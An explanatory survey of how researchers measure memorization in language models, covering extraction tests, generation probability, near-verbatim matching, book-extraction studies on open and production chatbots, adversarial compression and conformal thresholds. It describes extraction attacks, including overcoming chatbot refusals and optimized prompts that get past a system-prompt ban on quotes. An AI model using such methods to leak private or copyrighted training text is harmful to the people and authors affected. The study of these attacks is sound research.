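# Measuring memorization separately from generalization in large models

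## Why reproducing training data and learning patterns are hard to tell apart

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large collection of documents to predict text. It can write sentences that appear in none of those documents, and it can also reproduce some of the documents word for word. Memorization is the information a model holds about particular training items beyond what the general patterns in the data would let it predict. A model generalizes when it succeeds on an item by using patterns shared across the data, without relying on having seen that item. The difference matters for judging whether a model can leak private or copyrighted text, and whether a high test score reflects ability or earlier exposure to the answers.

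Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024) note in their survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* that memorization has no universally accepted definition. In practice, a correct or familiar output looks the same whether the model reproduced training data or applied a learned pattern.

A model can produce text that occurs in its training data without having memorized it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of answering "What is 2 to the power 100?" with 1267650600228229401496703205376. That answer may be in the training data, but anyone who can multiply can work it out. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization in Large Language Models* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) gives the example of completing "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". This completion may also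 be in the training data, but "John Doe" is a stock placeholder name, so a model could predict it without having seen that sentence. A private person's phone number is different, because a model that had never seen the number could not predict it after "her phone number is".

A model too weak to do a calculation might still give the right digits because they appeared on a web page in its training data, so two models can give the same answer for different reasons. A real phone number in an output doesn't prove memorization either. Gizmodo (2026) reported that a software developer in Israel began to get customer-service calls after Google's Gemini gave out his number. The model might have memorized the number, found it in a web search, or generated plausible digits that happened to be his.

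### Tokens, probabilities and loss

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words, punctuation marks or digits. Given any sequence of tokens, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a longer continuation y₁ … yₙ is the product of the probabilities at each step:

P(y₁ … yₙ | prompt) = P(y₁ | prompt) × P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | prompt, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

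If a seven-digit phone number is split into one token per digit, a model with no information about the number can do no better than one in ten for each digit, or one in ten million for the whole number. A model that gives each correct digit a probability of 0.9 gives the whole number a probability of about 0.48.

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, to lower the loss. The loss on a passage is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it, usually divided by the number of tokens. With natural logarithms, the loss is measured in nats. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 nats, and a token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6.

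This formula does not separate memorization from generalization. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) point out that the "optimal" solution to the training task is to memorize which token follows every prefix (the first part of a passage) in the training set. Learning grammar or arithmetic also lowers the loss. Training favors one over the other only to the extent that one is easier to find.

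To generate text, a program picks a token using the model's probabilities, appends it to the prompt and repeats. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so a given prompt has only one continuation. Sampling picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, and a common variant, top-k sampling, picks only from the k most likely. The choice of method affects what a model appears to have memorized. If each correct digit of a seven-digit phone number has a probability of 0.2 and the nine other digits are equally likely, greedy decoding produces the whole number every time, while sampling from all the digits produces it about once in 78,000 attempts.

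### The train-test gap is an average

The standard check against mistaking memorization for learning is to test the model on data it did not see in training. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) defines the generalization gap as the absolute difference between a model's error rate on its training sample and its probability of error on new data from the same source. For language models, researchers usually compare the average loss on training text with that on held-out test text. If the training loss is much lower, the model has overfitted.

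A small gap between training and test loss is good evidence about the typical training document but very weak evidence about any particular one. Suppose a model's loss is 3 nats per token on a million training documents of equal length, the same as on unseen text. If the model then memorized a hundred of those documents perfectly, their loss would fall to zero, but the average training loss would only drop from 3 to 2.9997, which is too small a change to notice.

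GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, had a training loss only about 10% below its test loss. Carlini and colleagues nevertheless got it to output hundreds of training passages word for word, including people's names and phone numbers, some of which occurred in a single training document. On average, training examples did not have noticeably lower losses than test examples, but the memorized ones did.

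Stopping training before a model overfits does not prevent memorization. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added one sentence containing a social security number to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small network on the result. They stopped when the loss on separate validation text reached its minimum, the point after which further training makes a model worse on new data. Given the opening of the sentence and the first three digits of the number, the network produced the rest under greedy decoding. It had about 600,000 parameters, far too few to store the whole dataset, and the number was of no use for predicting financial news. They also trained two versions of a larger model with different settings. The two versions reached nearly identical accuracy but memorized an inserted random phrase to very different degrees.

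Recent work finds the same with newer models. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) finds that the one-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of openly documented language models, does much of its memorization early in training. *TRAP* (2026) compares successive checkpoints, or saved versions, of one-billion-parameter models as they train on a set of essays. The checkpoints' validation losses differed by less than 0.02 nats, but the amount of private information they leaked differed by about a factor of two.

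Averaging over a whole document also hides memorization of part of it. *TRAP* tracks 35 training configurations past their validation minimum. Measures computed only on the secret worsen in 91 to 94% of the configurations, while measures averaged over every token of the example distinguish the longer training from the shorter in only 66 to 69%.

Today's models see most of their training text about once, which may limit how much they memorize. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes tests on Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, in which standard scores separated training text from test text barely better than chance. The proposed explanation is partly the single pass over a very large corpus and partly near-duplicates, texts that differ only by small edits, which blur the line between seen and unseen text. But this result describes typical documents, not every document.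 *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports continued training of existing models on a chosen set of documents. Models with 1 to 13 billion parameters memorized less than 1% of these documents on average after up to six passes, whereas 70-billion-parameter models memorized roughly 5% after one pass. One exposure can therefore be enough, at least for a large model under those training settings.

### Networks that can memorize anything still generalize

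Image classifiers can have enough capacity to memorize their training data, so we can't conclude that their success comes from patterns by arguing that they have no room to memorize. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained networks on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, after replacing the labels with random ones. The networks still fit the training set, which they could do only by memorizing it, because no pattern connects a picture with a random label.

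The networks fitted random labels without any change to their settings. A version of the Inception network with about 1.6 million parameters reached 100% accuracy on the training images whether the labels were true or random. On test images, it scored 85.75% after training on true labels and 9.78% after training on random labels, about what guessing among ten classes would give. On ImageNet, with a million training images in 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

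Zhang and colleagues also randomized only some of the labels. The networks still fitted every training example, and their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. So at intermediate levels of randomization, the same network was learning the pattern in the correct labels while memorizing the random ones.

A network that has the capacity to memorize an entire dataset may still learn patterns from it, and perfect training accuracy does not show which has happened. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) takes this capacity to show only that what an architecture can fit does not explain how well it generalizes. The explanation is still disputed. A popular answer is that training favours the simplest of the models that fit the data perfectly, but Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem connects this kind of simplicity with success on new data.

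The two processes may even depend on each other. *Reason to Rote* (2025) cites other work for the claim that memorization is essential to generalization when the data contain many rare cases. If a model sees only one example of an unusual type, it may handle the next one best by remembering the first.

A private phone number in ordinary text resembles a random label among true ones. Zhang and colleagues knew which labels were random because they had randomized them. Nobody has a list of the comparable items in a web-scale training set, so researchers have to measure memorization item by item.

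### Four questions about a single item

The obvious measurement is the probability of the suffix, the part of a training passage that follows the prefix, when the prefix is the prompt. Tiwari and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show why a high value is ambiguous. With p for the prefix and s for the suffix,

P(s | p) = P(s) × P(p | s) / P(p)

P(s | p) can be large because P(s) is large, meaning that the suffix is common after all sorts of prefixes, as "John Doe" is. It can also be large because P(p | s) / P(p) is large, meaning that the suffix goes with this prefix in particular, as a phone number goes with its owner's name. In the largest Llama and OPT models tested, 55 to 90% of the sequences that a plain probability criterion would label as memorized were merely common. The analysis fails for the power of two, however. Its 31 digits are rare in general and go with one particular question,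 so they would be classed as memorized even if the model had worked them out.

Researchers' metrics address four different questions, and much confusion comes from treating an answer to one as an answer to another.

To find out whether a model can output an item, researchers use extraction, which means prompting the model to reproduce a memorized training passage. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, calls memorization a fact about the model and extraction a fact about its outputs, and adds that not all memorized training data can be extracted.

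One test for memorization is whether a model assigns an item a higher probability than comparable unseen text. The texts must be comparable because, as Carlini and colleagues point out in *The Secret Sharer*, any decent model of English should assign a higher probability to "Mary had a little lamb" than to "correct horse battery staple", even if only the latter was in its training data. A phone number, for example, should be compared with other numbers in the same format. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) hold that a claim of extraction is valid only if it includes such a comparison.

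To measure an item's counterfactual memorization, researchers train models with and without the item and compare how well they perform on it. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an English speaker and a German speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. Their recitations are identical, but the German speaker had less to memorize because they could have guessed many of the words.

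Morris and colleagues measure how many bits a model stores about an item, counting only the information beyond what a model of the general patterns would supply. Seven random digits contain about 23 bits, so a model that gives the right number a probability of 0.48 holds about 22 of them.

For a model that has memorized the phone number and can do the arithmetic, the definitions lead one to expect these answers:

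| Question | Private phone number | 2 to the power 100 | "John Doe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the model output it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is it likelier than comparable unseen text? | Yes | No | No |
| Would the model do as well without it? | No | Yes | Yes |
| How many bits about it are stored? | About 22 | Close to none | Close to none |

Training on real text can leave a detectable trace in a model even when the model would almost never output that text. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained GPT-2-style models on different random halves of a pool of web text. They compared models trained with and without a given text to judge whether that text was in the training data of a 140-million-parameter model, a task known as membership inference. Of the 1,000 texts they flagged most strongly,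 713 were training data, compared with about 500 expected from random picks. Yet they could not extract any of the 713 with meaningful probability. The easiest to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

The order in which a model appears to memorize items can also depend on the metric. Ghosh and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on strings from an artificial language and followed three that occurred with different frequencies. When they counted a string as memorized once its loss fell below a fixed threshold, the most frequent came first, at epoch 6 (an epoch is one pass through the data), and the others followed at epochs 10 and 12. When they instead compared the same training run with models that had never seen the string, the order reversed and the rarest came first. The frequent string shared more of its grammar with the rest of the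 data, so a model could predict it fairly well without having seen it, and training on the string itself took longer to make a difference.

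## Extracting training text by prompting a model

The most common way to show that a model has memorized a passage is to prompt the model until it reproduces it. In the standard test, the researcher already has the training data and proceeds as follows:

1. Take a passage of 100 tokens from the training data.
2. Split it into a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix.
3. Give the model the prefix and nothing else.
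4. Generate 50 tokens by greedy decoding.
5. Count the passage as extracted if those 50 tokens match the suffix exactly.

Researchers call this discoverable extraction, and the share of passages that meet the test is the model's extraction rate. The test works well for base models, which continue whatever text they receive. Chatbots have had further training to answer users, so they often do not continue a bare prefix even when they have memorized the rest.

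### How the test took shape

Carlini and colleagues, studying GPT-2, called a string extractable if some prompt makes it the model's most likely continuation. They generated a large amount of text, picked out 1,800 samples that looked memorized, and confirmed with GPT-2's creators that more than 600 were in the training data word for word. Taken literally, the definition covers any string, because a prompt can contain the string and an instruction to repeat it. The researchers avoided this problem by keeping their prompts short. A bigger limitation was that their search could only find text the model produced. Finding about 600 examples from 40 gigabytes of training text proves that GPT-2 memorized some of it, but barely helps estimate how much.

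In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) prompted models with the first 32 tokens of a document and compared the output with how the document actually continued. For text generated without a prompt, they counted a token as memorized if it belonged to a run of 50 tokens copied from the training data. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) prompted models with passages from the training data and counted the 50 tokens that followed each passage as memorized only if the model reproduced them exactly. Using this definition, they estimated that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, had memorized at least 1% of the Pile, its 800-gigabyte training set. They tested samples of about 50,000 passages because testing every passage would have taken more than 30 years on a single graphics processor.

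The length of the suffix matters because a short match may be a common phrase or come from the prompt. Cooper describes fifty tokens, about 37 English words, as the accepted minimum for a claim of extraction. A match that long is unlikely to be a coincidence, although number sequences and boilerplate can still meet the minimum.

Researchers have more freedom in choosing the prefix length, and their choice greatly affects how much text they extract. On a sample weighted towards passages that are repeated in the training data, Carlini and colleagues extracted 33% of passages from the six-billion-parameter model with 50-token prefixes and 65% with 450-token prefixes. The shorter prefixes therefore missed about half of what the longer ones extracted.

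### From one greedy answer to a probability

Greedy decoding produces one continuation per prompt, so the standard test gives a yes or a no. But people usually sample from a model, and they can try more than once. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes measuring the generation probability, p, which is the chance that the model outputs exactly this suffix under a given sampling rule. It is the product of the probabilities of the suffix's 50 tokens.

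The chance of failing n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To reach a chance of at least q, a user needs n ≥ log(1 − q) / log(1 − p) attempts.

Suppose that 49 of the 50 suffix tokens each have a probability of 0.99 and the remaining one has 0.4, while another token at that position has 0.6. Greedy decoding always picks the other token, so the standard test reports a failure. But p, the probability of sampling the whole suffix, is 0.99⁴⁹ × 0.4, or about 0.24. A user who samples 11 times has a 95% chance of getting the whole suffix at least once.

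Hayes and colleagues found a case like this in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. The model's most likely token matched the training text for the first 36 tokens of the suffix. At the 37th, the correct token was only the second most likely, so greedy decoding diverged from the training text and never returned to it. If the correct token had been chosen there, greedy decoding would have reproduced the rest of the suffix. Under top-k sampling with k = 40, the model produced the full suffix with a probability of 16.2%.

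A researcher can find p without drawing samples by running the model once over the prefix and the real suffix together and reading off the probability of each suffix token, a procedure known as teacher forcing. This is faster than generating 50 tokens one by one, and it also distinguishes between passages that get the same result on the standard test. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much more extraction risk do we find*, compare a suffix with a probability of 0.5, which should appear about once in two samples, with one at 0.002, which should appear about once in 500.

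Of 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, which are part of the Pile, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% from the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. With repeated top-k sampling, the rate levelled off at 9.04%. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the rates were 3.07% with greedy decoding and 16.07% with top-k sampling. The rate levels off because top-k sampling only picks from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, so it can never produce a suffix that contains a token outside that set.

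The standard test can also overstate how likely someone is to extract a passage by sampling only a few times. If every token of a suffix is the model's most likely choice, with a probability of 0.9, greedy decoding always produces the suffix. But the probability p of sampling the whole suffix is only 0.5%, so a user would need about 135 attempts for a 50% chance of producing it. Hayes and colleagues found that when they required a 99.9% chance of success on each passage, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model needed more than 169 attempts per passage to approach the greedy rate.

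The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, which was trained on the same data. But GPT-Neo had the higher rate for any given number of attempts and required chance of success. A developer who measured only the greedy rate would have wrongly concluded that GPT-Neo was safer.

Counting extracted passages by probability requires a cut-off. Several later studies count a 50-token suffix as extracted if p is at least 0.1%, a threshold they checked on text the models had never seen. Reaching even 0.1% requires the token probabilities to have a geometric mean of at least about 0.87. At most nine of the 50 tokens can differ from the model's most probable token at that position, because any other token has a probability of at most one half, and ten halves multiplied together are less than 0.1%.

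### Copies with small differences

An exact-match test doesn't count a passage as extracted if it differs from the training text by even a comma. Near-verbatim extraction allows a few differences, usually measured by edit distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) accept up to five edits in 50 tokens.

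One of their examples is a sentence from *The Great Gatsby*, a novel in the training data of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 1 model. The model's greedy continuation has an ellipsis where the book has a full stop, so it fails the standard test. It has a probability of 0.148, while the exact text has 0.143 and a third version, two edits away, has 0.067. A reader would consider all three to be copies of the same sentence, so it makes sense to measure the total probability of every continuation within the allowed number of edits.

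That total is hard to compute. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to replace up to two tokens in a 50-token suffix, before counting insertions and deletions. Sampling doesn't help much. If the total is 1%, it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one match. Reliably estimating a total as low as 0.1% takes about 100,000 samples per passage.

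A form of beam search, a method that follows several continuations at once, can estimate the probability that a model will reproduce a passage nearly verbatim. The search keeps a list of 20 partial continuations. At each step it extends each one with the 40 most likely next tokens, then keeps the 20 most probable of the resulting 800 candidates. At the last token it keeps all 800, discards those more than five edits from the real suffix, and adds up the probabilities of the rest. This sum is a lower bound on the true total, because any continuations the search missed would only add to it. The search should rarely miss much when a passage is strongly memorized, since a continuation with a total probability of 0.1% must use likely tokens at almost every step. In one test the bound was 89.4% of an estimate from repeated sampling, and it took about as much compute as drawing 20 samples.

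The table gives extraction rates for 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model. The second row gives lower bounds.

| | Exact match | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Generation probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The most inclusive measure counted about four times as many passages as the standard test. All of these rates stayed near zero on text from after the model's training cut-off, so the looser criteria were not just counting predictable text.

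The gap between near-verbatim and exact extraction grows with model size. For *The Great Gatsby*, counting near-verbatim matches added 76 passages to the exact ones in the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 1,606 in the 70-billion-parameter model. For 1,289 of those 1,606 passages, the exact suffix had zero probability under top-k sampling. Many of the differences were trivial, such as a space after a dash. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have seen several editions of the novel.

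The number of edits to allow when matching a model's output to its training text depends on the item. Five edits hardly alter a paragraph of a novel, but they can change a phone number into another person's.

### Average rates and single books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied probabilistic extraction to whole books. They tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They drew half of the 200 at random and chose the rest to include popular titles, obscure ones and works by authors who had sued Meta.

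For each book, the researchers took a 100-token passage from the beginning and measured the probability that the model would generate the second half (the suffix) from the first. They repeated this every ten characters through the book, which yields about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. The overlap matters because nobody outside the developer knows where the text was split for training, and a passage may be easy to extract from one starting point and hard to extract from another a few words away. They then computed coverage, the share of a book's characters that lie in at least one suffix with a generation probability above a chosen threshold.

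Most models had memorized little of most books. Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception. At the 0.1% threshold, its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96%. *The Alchemist*, one of the randomly drawn books, had a coverage of 49.1% in that model, against 3.9% in DeepSeek V1 67B and 5.8% in Qwen 2.5 72B, which are about the same size. Coverage at a stricter threshold of 1% shows how far both the book and the model matter:

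| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

All three models had trained on Books3. The result for *Harry Potter* would badly mislead an author who wanted to know whether Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *Sandman Slim*. The usual average over random passages would be no better. The model's average extraction rate on Books3 was only about 0.6%. It could have that average if it had memorized six of every thousand books completely, assuming equal length, or if it had memorized a few sentences from every book. A random sample can't distinguish these cases unless it includes many passages from the same book. A sample of ten thousand passages from Books3 would include none from about 95% of the books.

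The passage-by-passage test requires the tester to have the book, because each prompt is 50 tokens of the real text. High coverage therefore does not mean that a user could extract the whole book as one continuous text. The researchers tried to do this with *Harry Potter*. They gave Llama 3.1 70B only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the start of the first sentence, and had it continue from its own output by beam search, 50 tokens at a time. The only other text they had to supply was chapter headings, because the model tended to stop at the end of a chapter. The result was a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a word-level similarity of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. They describe this as an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

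Extracting a passage from a model does not always show where the model learned it. The seven largest models all reproduced the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. Both contain famous quotations that many websites repeat, so the models could have memorized them without training on the novel.

### Books from production chatbots

Developers of commercial chatbots normally keep the weights private, and outsiders often can't see the token probabilities either, so they have to judge memorization from the text the model returns. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue exactly as in the original, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at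 first, so the researchers had to overcome those refusals before they could measure anything.

When the output is tens of thousands of words long, it would be misleading either to require an exact match of the whole or to count every shared phrase. The researchers looked for runs of words that appeared in the same order in both the output and the book. They joined runs separated by one or two words, discarded anything shorter than 20 words, joined the remaining runs across gaps of up to ten words, and kept only blocks with at least 100 matching words. This is far stricter than the 37-word convention, and it misses text that the model reproduced out of order.

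For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* the results were:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-verbatim block |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |

Even the shortest of these blocks is about 22 times the 37-word minimum, so memorization is the only plausible explanation. The table is not a ranking of the models, because Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each and reported the runs that recovered the most. The book is also not typical. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose titles that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized, and even so, most of their experiments on books in copyright recovered 10% or less.

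Researchers recovered only 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* from Grok 3, but the book is so long that this came to about 3,700 words. They recovered none of it from GPT-4.1, though the model did write a scene with the same characters and events in different words. A test that matches wording does not detect that kind of knowledge.

Newer models have replaced all four, so these figures describe the chatbots of 2025. A later test, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), also used models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. The experimenters fine-tuned each model on books by one author, then prompted it with plot summaries of excerpts from books they had left out. They sampled 100 completions per excerpt across 81 test books. The highest reported coverage of a book was 85 to 90%.

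Cooper argues that the coverage figures are not valid evidence of memorization. They count any run of five matching words, from any completion, anywhere in the book. A book of 300 excerpts yields 30,000 completions, about 100 times as much text as the book, so ordinary phrases such as "two cups on the table" have many chances to match. When a phrase occurs six times in a book, one match covers all six places. The plot summaries are also a problem because they follow the order of the original and often contain its wording. The experimenters removed five-word overlaps with the prompt, but shorter phrases borrowed from the summaries could still help a model rebuild a sentence.

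*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* also reports unbroken matches of hundreds of words for some books. Cooper accepts these as genuine extraction but disputes the claim that the models can reproduce most of a book. Cooper has co-authored many of the studies that use the 50-token standard and so has a stake in it. But whatever match length is used, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* lacks a control experiment to show how much coverage the procedure would report without any memorization, so the 85 to 90% can't be divided into memorized text and coincidence.

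### What comes before the prefix

The standard test gives the model a prefix on its own, which rarely happens in use. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a document collection and puts the results before the user's text. Some earlier work suggested that this reduces leakage of training data. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested the idea passage by passage in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*

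They tested three chat-trained models with seven or eight billion parameters on 50,000 random passages of web text from the Pile. For each passage, they measured the probability of a 32-token suffix after three prompts: the prefix alone, the most relevant document in their collection plus the prefix, and the least relevant document plus the prefix. They counted a suffix as exposed if its probability was above about one in nine million.

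Most of the exposed passages were exposed in all three conditions, and this group grew with the length of the prefix. Most of the passages that changed status started close to the threshold. When a document was added, more of them dropped below it than rose above it, so the average rate fell, in line with the earlier work. But some passages were exposed only when a document preceded the prefix, so a test with bare prefixes would have missed them.

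The choice of document mattered less when the prefix was longer. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 32-token prefixes, switching from an irrelevant to a relevant document reduced the probability of the typical exposed suffix by a factor of about 3.5. With 128-token prefixes, the switch reduced it by about 4%.

Chat formatting had a stronger effect. When Satvaty and colleagues put the prefix inside the markers that separate a user's turn from the assistant's, measured memorization fell substantially in all three models, even though their weights were unchanged.

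These results are weaker evidence of memorization than those of the book studies. The suffixes are shorter than the conventional 50 tokens, and the threshold is about 9,000 times lower than 0.1%. Some of the stable passages may be boilerplate that a model would predict after any document. The comparison between conditions is more reliable because it uses the same passages each time, and the pattern held at higher and lower thresholds.

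### When extraction fails

A failed extraction shows only that one prompt, one decoding method and one number of attempts did not produce the text. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. But in Cooper and colleagues' tests, coverage of several books levelled off well short of the whole text as prefixes grew longer, and some passages stayed below the threshold at every prefix length. The model may not have memorized those passages, or extracting them may require a different prompt.

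Extraction from a chatbot can also fail because the chatbot refuses to continue. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, so the table shows only 4.0% of the book as extracted. When Ahmed and colleagues started again from the openings of later chapters, they found memorized text that the first run had not reached.

All four chatbots in that study failed to continue two other books. *The Society of Unknowable Objects* is a novel published in July 2025, after their training had ended, so they could not have been trained on it. *The Duchess War* came out in 2012 and is in Books3, so they may have been trained on it. The outputs alone don't show whether a model was never trained on a book, was trained on it but did not memorize it, or memorized it but did not reproduce it.

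For open-weight models, a researcher can look for memorization too weak for the memorized text to appear in sampled output. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues compared the probabilities of training passages with those of text that the model could not have memorized. When they tested Llama 3.1 70B on books, they found that a generation probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ can be evidence of memorization. At a billion attempts a second, a passage with that probability would take about 30 billion years on average to appear once.

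## Checking extraction against text the model has never seen

A model can output a training passage that it has not memorized if the prompt contains the passage. Cooper gives the example of a user who types the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and tells a chatbot to repeat it. The chatbot only has to copy the sentence from the prompt, so its success is not evidence that it memorized the book.

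In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues turned this example into an experiment with OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a version trained for chat. They told it to repeat the first 50 tokens of 3,000 Wikipedia articles from its training data and of 3,000 articles from after its training cut-off. The model repeated 70.1% of the training texts exactly and 70.6% of the later ones. A researcher who tested only the training texts could have mistaken the 70.1% for an extraction rate.

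Repetitive text causes the same problem without any instruction to copy. A base model that receives "I love you I love you" will probably continue the pattern, whatever its training data contained. In an informal check, Llama 3.1 70B did the same with the meaningless phrase "green pizza telescope". Carlini and colleagues found false positives of this kind with GPT-2. To filter them out, they looked for text that GPT-2 gave a much higher probability than one would expect from a smaller model or a file-compression program.

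A researcher can check an extraction procedure by also running it on similar text that the model has never seen. If the model produces the unseen text as often as the training text, the procedure is not detecting memorization.

### Short prompts for longer texts

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, proposed a test that does not use the text's own prefix. They look for the shortest prompt of any kind, even gibberish, that makes the model output a given training text under greedy decoding. They then compute the adversarial compression ratio:

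ratio = tokens in the text / tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it

"Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression" counts a text as memorized if it is longer than the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it. The argument is that a prompt shorter than the text can't supply all of it, so the rest must be stored in the model's weights.

The search for a prompt starts with five random tokens, which an optimizer changes to try to make the model output the text. If it succeeds, the search continues with one fewer token. If it fails, the search continues with five more. The search may miss the shortest prompt, and then the true ratio is higher than the measured one.

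This test can detect memorization that a developer has hidden. Schwarzschild and colleagues used a system prompt to tell Llama-2-7B-chat not to give famous quotes. The model then refused an ordinary request for one, so a test with ordinary prompts would have suggested that it no longer held the text. But a few optimized tokens still made it produce the quote, and the number needed was nearly the same as without the instruction.

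The method's weakness is that a model can also fill in the predictable words of a sentence it has never seen. To check for this, Schwarzschild and colleagues tried their method on 100 strings of random tokens and on news sentences published after the models' training. They never found a prompt shorter than the target, and concluded that the method was robust against false positives. But random strings are far harder to predict than English, and news reports are not much like famous quotations, which were the method's main success. The researchers also ran these checks only on Pythia models, not on the chat model they had used to show hidden memorization.

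Cooper and colleagues tried the method on Llama 2 13B with two quotations from athletes. The first was the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's much-repeated line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", which is 17 tokens long. A 14-token prompt produced it, for a ratio of 1.21. The second was a 23-token remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson about thinking through the worst possible scenario and then doing something about it. A 22-token prompt produced it, for a ratio of 1.05. The method counts any ratio above 1 as memorization, so it classified Brunson's remark as memorized even though he made it during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model was trained.

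This counterexample has limits. In 11 of 16 runs, the released code reported success for a prompt that did not produce the text when the model generated from it, so Cooper and colleagues instead required the quotation's tokens to have a geometric mean probability of at least 0.9. For 23 tokens, that guarantees only about a 9% chance of sampling the whole quotation, which is weaker than the original requirement that greedy decoding produce it. The Brunson prompt also contained several words of the quotation, including "allowed", "worst" and "scenario", and a rule against such overlap might have pushed the ratio below 1. One case can show that a ratio above 1 is not sufficient evidence of memorization, but this one does not show how often the method fails or that Llama 2 had not memorized the Gretzky line.

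Raising the required ratio to 1.5 or 2 would reduce false positives, but the right value depends on the ratios that unseen quotations reach.

### Setting the threshold from matched controls

Cooper and colleagues propose setting the threshold for any extraction test from matched controls: non-members that resemble the tested items in source, style, format and length. The procedure has five steps:

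1. Choose the candidates, which are the passages to test, and N matched controls.
2. Fix the model, the prompts, the decoding method and the score. The score is usually the generation probability of the suffix.
3. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate.
4. Score the controls and find the threshold that corresponds to that rate.
5. Score each candidate in exactly the same way, and claim memorization only if its score is above the threshold.

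They call this a conformal test, after a family of statistical methods that rely on the rank of a score among other scores. For each candidate, the researcher calculates a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

With 999 controls and a false-positive rate of 1%, a candidate counts as memorized when p is at most 0.01. The numerator can then be at most 10, so no more than nine controls may equal or beat the candidate, which means it must score higher than the tenth-highest control. Suppose that control has a generation probability of 0.0002. A candidate with a probability of 0.0003 passes, although it would appear only about once in 3,300 samples, while one with a probability of 0.0002 or lower fails.

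This gives a 1% false-positive rate. If the candidate is a non-member picked in the same way as the controls, its score is equally likely to have any rank from first to thousandth among the 1,000 scores. Its chance of ranking in the top ten is therefore 10 in 1,000, whatever the distribution of scores.

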